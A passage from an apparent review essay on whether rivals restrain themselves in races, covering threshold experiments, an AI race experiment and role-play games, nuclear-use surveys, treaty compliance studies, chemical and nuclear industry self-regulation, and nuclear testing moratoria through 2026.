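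In one version, the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If everyone gave 15, a player who held back one chip would save 95 cents and lose €15, so the group was in an assurance game. Most groups reached the threshold. Groups also did well when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, since even a €10 loss is much more than the 95 cents saved by holding back a chip.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain and could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. The 5-cent return raises that player's gain to 20 cents, but the chip costs €1. Each player therefore does better by withholding the chip, even though contributing it would gain the ten players €2 in total, as in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, the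 range would have to shrink to about 16 chips before a player had reason to contribute the last one. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range in a 2014 follow-up study, and groups did far better once it was narrow enough.

The difference between these two kinds of uncertainty matters for technology races. Rivals who disagree about how bad a disaster would be may still restrain themselves, provided they agree on where the danger begins. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how far they can safely advance, but real developers do not. If each step adds only a little to the risk, a company can tell itself that its next step will hardly matter.

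### Two companies race for £2

Fewer researchers have put human players into something like a technology race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is the closest attempt so far. In it, 340 people recruited online and paired as rival companies finished the experiment. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

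The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out its earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had raced, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser faced no such risk. The table shows the points a player could expect if each side made the same choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
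| Both restrain | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Races against a restrained rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both race | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Restrains against a racing rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the lowest risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, and two racers earn slightly more than two restrained players. At the higher risks, a player who had to choose between always racing and always restraining would be in an assurance game. But players could also mix the two, which made restraint fragile. A player who raced in one round and restrained in the rest would beat a rival who always restrained, with only about a 12 per cent chance of a setback even at the highest risk setting. That player could expect about 97 points.

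Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would race less at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent. Both groups raced 56 per cent of the time. Willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict who would race. A group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent raced more often, 64 per cent of the time, but the researchers added that group later. South Africans made up about two-thirds of it and less than a quarter of the 60 per cent group. The difference in racing was not statistically significant after adjustment for participants' backgrounds.

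Looking for other patterns, the researchers found that a player's odds of racing more than doubled if the rival had raced in the previous round. They see this as evidence that unsafe development spreads through imitation or self-defence. But part of the pattern may arise because some pairs were more inclined to race from the start. In the main analysis, players who had just shown restraint had about 90 per cent higher odds of racing if the rival had raced. In a supplementary analysis that allows for differences between pairs, the increase was about 33 per cent, just short of statistical significance.

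The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just restrained, those who were ahead were less likely to race in the next round, but only one of the two main estimates was statistically significant. But among players who had just raced, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to race again.

The design also leaves out the shared disaster that could make mutual restraint attractive in a real AI race, because a player who came second faced no risk. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one. It does suggest that a higher private risk may do little to slow a race when one quick step can win the prize.

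### What Americans say about using nuclear weapons

Survey researchers have studied public support for using nuclear weapons, a step widely seen as dangerous. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the site, having been told that both would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did.

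Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) made using a nuclear weapon harder to justify morally. In its scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and an American invasion had stalled. Respondents could continue the ground war, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to shock the government into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb, and 59 per cent said they would approve if the president used it. When the bomb would kill two million civilians, 48 per cent still preferred it and 59 per cent would still approve.

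The gap between the last two figures suggests that some people who would not choose such a strike would go along with it. A president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a war like this one could probably count on a good deal of public support, at least at first.

The surveys may not reveal a settled attitude. Sagan and Valentino also tried a version that offered a negotiated peace, under which Iran's supreme leader would keep a purely religious role, and only about 40 per cent then preferred the bomb. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) reran the survey with changes and found less support among people first asked to think about the laws of war. Respondents also knew how many soldiers would die in the invasion and could assume that the bomb would end the war, neither of which an adviser could guarantee.

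### Officials at the table

Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), by contrast, found that American civilian officials and military officers were markedly reluctant to use nuclear weapons in war games, even in severe crises. Pauly examined declassified records of games that the American government held during the Cold War, in which teams worked through an imagined crisis as it developed.

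Experience may well explain part of why the officials showed more restraint than the survey respondents, but the two groups also faced different tasks. The respondents had to pick one of two plans against an enemy that could not strike back in kind. The officials could stall, negotiate or look for an intermediate option, and many of their games involved the Soviet Union or its allies, so a first nuclear strike might have brought another in return. They also had to defend their choices to colleagues. Ordinary citizens might have held back too under the same conditions.

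The war games are limited as evidence because no one died if a player got it wrong. Officials may also have worried that colleagues would remember who chose to use nuclear weapons, and that it would hurt their careers. This would make them look more restrained than they might be in a war. Leaders in a real crisis would be tired, frightened and under attack, which could also make them less restrained.

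### Role-played AI races

The players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI, showed almost no restraint at the decisive moment. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies from each country. Each turn represents two years, in which teams choose policies and research projects and may keep some of these secret. The final prize is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

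No team delayed that deployment because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every session. Companies pressed governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The prospect of such an attack, which Katzke and Futerman expect to make a race unattractive, evidently did not persuade these leaders to slow down.

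Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology together. The facilitator could then ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one party with substantial research capacity did not comply. Cheating was easier when the players had put less effort into verification. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and wrote strict verification into their treaties.

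Those findings rest on the memories of three facilitators, who designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games and compared notes as the games went on. Most of the patterns have no exact counts. The absence of any delay is easier to trust, since an exception would have been memorable.

The game's rules may explain much of this, though. The teams had victory conditions, and the decisive system usually arrived in the last turn, so the game ended before a cautious team could benefit from waiting. The designers also built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause trouble unless governments acted early. They meant it mainly as a teaching exercise, and players who spend an afternoon working towards a technology naturally want to see what happens when they switch it on.

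The choice of players, however, makes the result more striking. In at least 39 of the games, some participants worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. Groups from AI companies played four games, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk more than most people do. If such concern were enough to produce restraint, these players should have shown restraint.

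### Can students and players stand in for leaders?

Few heads of state or company directors have taken part in any of this research, so its value depends on how much they resemble the people who did. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments in which political elites and members of the public received the same treatment. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume. Where their attitudes differed, the cause was often demographic differences, such as age, sex and education, rather than expertise.

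His findings are more useful for judging the effect of a change than for predicting how many leaders would make a given choice. If people give up on a common effort when they cannot tell where the danger begins, leaders may do so too, since the reasoning does not depend on anything particular to students. The survey finding that 56 per cent of Americans preferred to bomb an Iranian city does not show how likely a president would be to order it.

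Experience does not reliably make people more calculating. Brad LeVeck and colleagues (2014) ran a bargaining game with 102 senior people from government and business, who averaged 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy. One player proposed how to divide a sum, and if the other refused, both got nothing. The senior players turned down low offers more often than students and members of the public did. A leader might similarly refuse an arrangement that would leave a rival slightly ahead, even if both sides then kept racing.

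The small stakes are harder to allow for. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment, the most a player could earn in a round was 30 cents, and in the AI race the whole prize was £2. Larger sums might make people more careful or more tempted by the prize, and none of these experiments can show which effect would be stronger when the prize is a decisive lead and the loss is a catastrophe.

Leaders also act for others. A chief executive answers to investors and a president to voters, and either might lose office for holding back long before any disaster arrived. In most of the money games, the player decided alone and bore the whole result. The teams in the war games were more like a company board, because their members had to argue their case to one another, but they did not have to answer to investors for a falling share price.

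Practice may be the most important difference. In the first game that Dal Bó and Fréchette's students played, a longer expected future did not make them more restrained. With R = 40, 54 per cent began with restraint when the chance of another round was 1/2, but only 37 per cent did when it was 3/4, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The students responded to the incentives only after they had played many games and seen how each choice turned out. A government or company racing for a decisive technology may have long experience of other rivalries, but it will probably face this one only once.

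## Statistical studies of states and industries

Researchers can compare many decisions that governments and companies made for their own reasons, with real money or security at stake. They cannot put a government or company through the same dilemma fifty times, as Dal Bó and Fréchette did with their students, and selection effects make the comparisons hard to interpret.

### Do great powers answer in kind?

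Political scientists study reciprocity between states by turning news reports into numbers. Coders record who did what to whom on which day, and score each event for cooperation or hostility. In Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank, a major strategic alliance scores 47, mild criticism −6, strong verbal hostility −16 and all-out war −102. Adding up the scores for each month gives two series for every pair of states, such as American acts towards the Soviet Union and Soviet acts towards the United States.

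The test for reciprocity is whether the Soviet score in one month helps to predict the American score in the next, after allowing for what the United States was already doing. The allowance matters because governments tend to repeat their own past behavior. In an invented example, each side's monthly score is half its own previous score plus a fifth of the other side's. If A makes a single friendly gesture worth 10, B scores 2 the next month, and both sides' scores stay higher until the effect fades. B's extra cooperation totals about 9.5 points, compared with none if its score depended only on its own past.

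Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), applied tests of this kind to four decades of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They found that the three powers responded to each other in kind, and that relations improved over time, with frequent setbacks. In a refined analysis a year later, they described each power's behaviour as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. The links among the three relationships were complex and uneven, so a model of two rivals may leave out a third state whose reactions matter.

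These results are encouraging for strategies such as GRIT, which depend on a rival reciprocating a first conciliatory step. But rivals that answer in kind also return hostility, which can prolong a race between them. The statistics also cannot rule out that both sides were reacting to something else, such as the end of a war in a third country. If one government expects the other's concession and makes its own first, the order of events will wrongly suggest that the first concession caused the second.

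Event data also have a weakness as evidence about restraint, because they record only actions that newspapers reported, which were mostly diplomatic. If a government quietly decides not to test a weapon, the data contain no record of it. Goldstein and Freeman's evidence therefore shows that great powers return each other's visible cooperation, but not that they return restraint in building weapons.

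### Does a rival remember?

Reciprocity from month to month requires only a short memory. In the reputation models described earlier, a player draws conclusions from a rival's whole record. Political scientists disagree about how much real leaders do this. Most of their work concerns a reputation for resolve, meaning a readiness to fight or run risks rather than give way.

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined crises among the European powers before the First World War. Mercer argued that people attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they like to circumstances. An adversary that stands firm may therefore gain a reputation for resolve, but one that backs down seldom gains a reputation for weakness, because its opponents assume it had no choice.

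In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged Britain and France before the Second World War, and how British and American leaders judged the Soviet Union in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He found that all these leaders looked mainly at the other side's military power and the interests it had at stake. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly issued ultimatums over Berlin and let the deadlines pass, but Western leaders took his later threats no less seriously.

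Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disputed this in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). Their main objection is that the sceptics looked for the effects of reputation in the records of crises. If states avoid challenging a government known for firmness, its reputation has had its effect before any crisis begins, and a historian who reads only those records will miss it. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, they argue that this approach has unintentionally biased the sceptics' results. They also think it misleading to set reputation against interests, because others infer a state's interests partly from its past conduct.

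They therefore looked at which states became involved in disputes in the first place. Using records of confrontations in which states threatened, displayed or used force, they tested whether a country's past actions predicted new disputes. They found a strong relationship, and states that had backed down faced more challenges. The relationship held for countries that had only observed the earlier dispute as well as for those that had taken part, and it persisted after changes of leader. It carried over less reliably from one kind of issue to another.

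A critic replied in War on the Rocks that it was not clear Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's tests measured what they were meant to measure. His counterexample was Saddam Hussein, who believed that the United States would carry out its threat and resisted anyway. This shows that a credible threat can fail, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo need not deny. The doubt about measurement is more serious, because records of disputes show what a state did, not what its rivals concluded from it. A state that keeps backing down may be weak in ways the researchers did not measure, and rivals may challenge it because of that weakness. Press, by contrast, could read what leaders said about their opponents but had only a few crises to study.

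Even if Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, a reputation for resolve differs from a reputation for restraint, and the same act can strengthen one and weaken the other. A government that cancels a missile may look trustworthy to one observer and easy to coerce to another. In their War on the Rocks article, they cite findings that governments that give way to separatists are more likely to face further challenges, and that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms. The alliance finding is closer to restraint because it concerns the benefits of keeping promises, but those promises were made to allies rather than rivals.

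A player using tit for tat needs its rival to believe that it will retaliate and that it will stop once the rival cooperates. If Mercer's argument extends to restraint, the second belief would be hard to create. The rival welcomes the player's restraint, so it will tend to attribute the restraint to a shortage of money or a technical failure.

### Do treaties change behaviour?

Compliance with a treaty is easier to measure, because its text records what each state promised. By the early 1990s many scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even without much threat of punishment. Some concluded that enforcement mattered little, and that most violations came from unclear wording or governments that lacked the means to comply.

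George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states comply so often because they tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose a treaty limits each side to 1,000 missiles. A state that had planned to build 950 will comply perfectly, and the treaty will have changed nothing. A limit of 700 would make it give up 250 missiles it wanted, so it would have a reason to cheat. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement, as the theory of repeated games implies. On this view, a high rate of compliance with shallow treaties is almost no evidence of how states would treat a demanding one.

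Compliance can mislead because of the selection effect as well as shallowness. Von Stein (2005) examined the selection effect in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. States that accept Article VIII promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that they were less likely than other states to impose such restrictions.

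Suppose that 45 of 50 signatories keep payments open and only 20 of 50 non-signatories do. If those 45 had opened their payments before they signed and always meant to keep them open, signing made no difference, despite the gap between the two groups. This was a real possibility, because the Fund encouraged states to accept Article VIII only once they had removed their restrictions and did not expect to need them again.

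von Stein built a statistical model of both the decision to sign and the later behaviour, so that she could allow for reasons for signing that nobody had measured. She found that the legal commitment had little power of its own once she had allowed for them. In her terms, the treaty mostly screened states instead of constraining them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection bias was a problem but rejected her conclusion. They argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence that willing states sign first does not show that signing has no effect. They also criticised her method for relying on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors were distributed. When they compared signatories with similar states that had not signed, they still found that the commitment made a difference.

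Their theoretical point is sound. A government might sign because it already favours open payments, and then find that its signature makes it harder to change course in a bad year. The statistical dispute is harder to settle. Matching makes signatories and non-signatories alike only in the respects researchers have measured, so it cannot account for a government's private determination. Von Stein's model tries to account for it, but relies on assumptions that matching does not need and that she could not test directly.

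Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and T. Camber Warren (2009) later found that the effect of signing depended on domestic politics, and that a shift in the governing party's orientation, to the left or the right, affected compliance. A promise may therefore be least reliable after a change of government, when other states most want to rely on it.

None of this directly tests restraint between enemies, because a state that keeps its payments open does not expose itself to attack if others restrict theirs. The dispute is useful mainly for its methods, which could be applied to other promises of restraint.

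### A chemical industry code without penalties

Companies in the same industry can also harm each other without meaning to. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

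Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required members to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone for this. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

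In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox examined whether an industry programme could work without sanctions. A company might improve because its peers would shame it, because its managers came to share new values, or because other members taught it better methods. Or it might join for the reputation and change nothing, since outsiders could not easily tell the members apart.

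King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants. To compare dangerous chemicals with milder ones, they gave each a weight based on the smallest spill that companies had to report by law, which was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

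Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this comparison could have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it had not speeded up improvement.

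The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before. The programme may have helped indirectly by turning critics' attention towards companies outside it. King and Lenox also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

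Selection here could bias the results in the opposite direction from the treaty case. If companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution, a useful programme can look worthless. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, which would make Dow's plant in Louisiana a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the programme should show the effect of membership.

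The 2013 version of the study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set a plant back by between three and four years. An earlier version, with fewer plants, had found no clear average effect. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found evidence of a substantial benefit.

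The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper for the company to clean up another, which may not always be true. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also point out that they tested only the pollution code. Since Bhopal was an accident, managers may have worked harder on the codes for preventing accidents. They suggest that membership might increase pollution because regulators may have watched members less closely, but their study was not designed to test this explanation.

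### A shared reputation

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This resembles the shared disaster in the models of races, except that the harm reaches competitors through public opinion and new laws instead of through the accident itself.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this kind of harm in the American chemical industry. When one company has an accident, investors may also mark down its competitors' shares. Barnett and King found that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry formed its new institution.

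The pollution studies make that result less reassuring, because Responsible Care seems to have made each company less vulnerable to its competitors' accidents without making members cut pollution any faster. If so, it weakened the shared fear that had led companies to set it up. Members may have become better at preventing accidents, in which case investors were right to worry less, but the emissions data cannot show this. King and Lenox add that protecting a reputation differs from protecting a fishery, because fishermen who overfish lose the fish, whereas a trade association can work on public perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

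### Inspection among nuclear operators

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Every company operating a nuclear power plant joined. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, visit each site, watch how people work and rate the plant. INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers.

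Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), gave the fullest account of INPO's early years, based on well over a hundred interviews. He described poor safety practices before the accident and dramatic improvement afterwards, and he saw INPO as a powerful force behind the improvement. His title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Well-run companies therefore had a direct interest in how the worst-run ones behaved.

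INPO could also put pressure on a company that ignored its advice. The industry's mutual insurer required its members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums. INPO could not close a plant itself, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

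Rees's evidence that safety improved is easier to accept than his explanation of why. Every operator joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no American plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this difficulty as a reason for studying the chemical industry, where many firms stayed out. People who had spent years building INPO may also have given it too much credit in interviews.

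The accident had other consequences that could explain the improvement. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that the accident brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, and the thesis *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* gives the NRC's reforms part of the credit for safer plants. Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) disputes that the NRC became much more effective, citing high-priority safety problems that the agency had left unresolved for nearly 20 years. If that criticism is right, INPO may deserve more of the credit, or the plants may have become less safe than the industry believed.

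### Why the two programmes differed

The two industries set up their programmes for similar reasons, but built them differently and worked under different conditions.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who belonged | 130 of about 1,500 firms in 1990 | Every American nuclear operator |
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Inspectors, including staff from other operators |
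| What a laggard faced | Offers of help and quiet pressure | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, possible referral to the NRC |
| Competition | Members competed with each other and with outsiders | Regulation limited competition |
| What members feared | A worse reputation and stricter laws | An accident that could threaten every plant |

King and Lenox suspect that the decisive difference was the threat of penalties from outsiders who can find out how a company behaves and have no stake in excusing it. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes also give members a forum for revising the rules.

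The explanation is plausible, but differences in competition could explain the contrast just as well. In the 1980s most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, and state regulators often let them recover the cost of safety work from their customers. An operator that shut down a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. A chemical company that spent more on pollution control than its competitors might well have lost sales. If this explanation is right, INPO succeeded partly because its members hardly competed with each other, and its methods might work less well among companies competing for the same market.

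The number of members could also matter, since a few dozen operators can watch each other more easily than hundreds of chemical firms can. The type of hazard could matter too, because a meltdown is sudden and impossible to hide, while a plant's excess emissions are gradual and hard for the public to notice. Because there are only two programmes and they differ in at least five ways, any one or combination of these differences could explain the results. Researchers also measured success differently, since the chemical studies compared emissions at thousands of plants and Rees relied largely on interviews.

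Studying more industries would help, but the industries with codes are not a random sample. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and the government saw an industry as unsafe or untrustworthy. Industries that nobody distrusted had little reason to adopt a code, so even a large collection of codes would provide little evidence of how those industries would behave under one.

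A change within a single programme offers a better test, because the industry and its hazards stay much the same. Responsible Care provided one when it began to require outside certification. The test is still imperfect because other things changed too. The association told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had also replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme.

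## Case histories of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

On three occasions between 1958 and 1987, the United States, the Soviet Union or both stopped some or all nuclear tests before any treaty required it. The first halt ended in a burst of new tests, a treaty followed the second within two months, and the United States declined to join the third. Many of the records are now open, so historians can often tell what the decision-makers were thinking, which researchers could only guess at in the statistical studies.

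### Three halts to nuclear testing

The four questions from the opening section give different answers for each halt.

| | 1958–61 | 1963 | 1985–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union | The United States, in the atmosphere only | The Soviet Union |
| Could it have gone ahead? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What did holding back cost? | Delays to new warheads | Little, since a long test series had just ended | Over 18 months of tests |
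| Could outsiders check? | Large explosions yes, preparations no | Yes, from fallout | Mostly |
| What did the rival do? | Held back, then resumed first | Signed a treaty | Kept testing |

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop if the West did. The Americans and British, who were about to begin large series of their own, went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a ban were due to open in Geneva. All three powers tested heavily before the deadline, and the Soviet Union exploded two more bombs just after it. All three then stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

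France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb within two days. In October it set off the largest bomb ever tested, of about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground tests in September and atmospheric tests the following April. In 1962 the two countries carried out about 175 tests between them, more than in any other year.

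The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told his weapons scientists about the new test series in July, so they were preparing it while the moratorium was still in force. American laboratories were less ready. In repeated-game terms, the Soviet Union gained a head start equal to the time the United States needed to prepare. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

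The United States was not fully open either. During the halt, the Los Alamos laboratory secretly conducted 35 experiments in which nuclear reactions in a warhead's core released less energy than a pound of TNT. The government did not count these as weapons tests, though Soviet officials might have done so if they had known about them.

Kennedy announced his own halt on 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington. He said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would soon begin talks in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 5 August the three powers signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

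The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), treated that summer as a trial of something close to Osgood's GRIT. The order of events fits GRIT, but the halt may not have caused the treaty. The governments had agreed to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Khrushchev, who was quarrelling with China, also had reasons to want better relations with the West.

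Atmospheric tests were also the easiest kind to give up, because aircraft could detect them by collecting fallout outside Soviet territory. The two countries failed to agree on a ban on underground tests because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Both then moved their testing underground, and about two-thirds of all their tests came after the treaty. The treaty ended most of the fallout but did little to slow weapons development.

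Mikhail Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and extended the halt repeatedly. The Reagan administration conducted more than twenty tests during the halt. It argued that the Soviet Union had hurried through its own tests beforehand, that nobody could verify a complete ban, and that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

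Gorbachev tried to meet the objection about verification in 1986 by letting American scientists working with a private environmental group install seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), attributes much of Soviet restraint to such contacts between scientists. The halt also strengthened opponents of testing in the American Congress. The House of Representatives voted in 1986 to restrict tests for a year, but the restriction never became law. In 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium that ended American explosive testing. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so Gorbachev's halt was at most one cause among several. Still, the halt suggests that a step a rival's government rejects may influence its legislature.

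### The testing norm since October 2025

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named states, including the United States, have ratified it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by September 2026 but that it was still not in force. The large powers' restraint is therefore voluntary.

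In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others missile flights. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

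In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said more specifically that the United States was ready to match secret low-yield tests by China and Russia, though Trump had yet to decide when (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). Yeaw's main evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor on 22 June 2020, which he attributed to a Chinese explosion in a large underground cavity that muffled the shock. China called the allegation an outright lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no unusual activity at the Chinese test site in satellite images and no conclusive evidence of an explosion.

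The international body that monitors for tests also detected nothing that looked like one, but its head said that its network can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Below that size, neither side can easily prove its case. Members of the cartel in Green and Porter's model have a similar problem when they see a low price and cannot tell whether somebody cheated, but the parties here also disagree about whether anything suspicious happened.

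The United States has a lot to lose if every country resumes nuclear testing. It has carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45, so its designers have far more data. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. On that view, the United States would gain little by racing first. Yeaw would answer that the others are already racing and that only the United States is showing restraint.

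Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, complained that Washington had not explained whether it meant to lift its moratorium on nuclear tests, the Hungarian newspaper Magyar Nemzet reported in *Továbbra sem látszik esély arra, hogy hatályba lépjen az Átfogó Atomcsend Szerződés* (2026). On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives under the Nevada desert to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests, according to its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026). Engineers placed the charge in a cavity about 300 metres down to imitate how a country might muffle a secret test, the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi explained in *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The newspaper added that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

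An experiment of that kind makes restraint easier to sustain because it narrows the range of tests that a rival could hide. American policy makes restraint depend on rivals meeting a condition that the United States cannot reliably check and says they have already broken. A government that wanted to test could therefore treat the condition as broken at any time.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 5 September 1991, two weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush asked his advisers for new ideas on nuclear weapons. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy all its short-range nuclear weapons for ground forces, about 2,150 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers and 450 older long-range missiles off alert.

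Gorbachev replied eight days later. He matched most of these steps, added cuts to nuclear mines and some air-defence warheads, and announced another year without nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed and extended the promises in January 1992. By May the tactical warheads stationed in other Soviet republics were in Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawals from overseas were complete. By comparison, negotiators had taken nine years to produce the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two presidents signed in July 1991.

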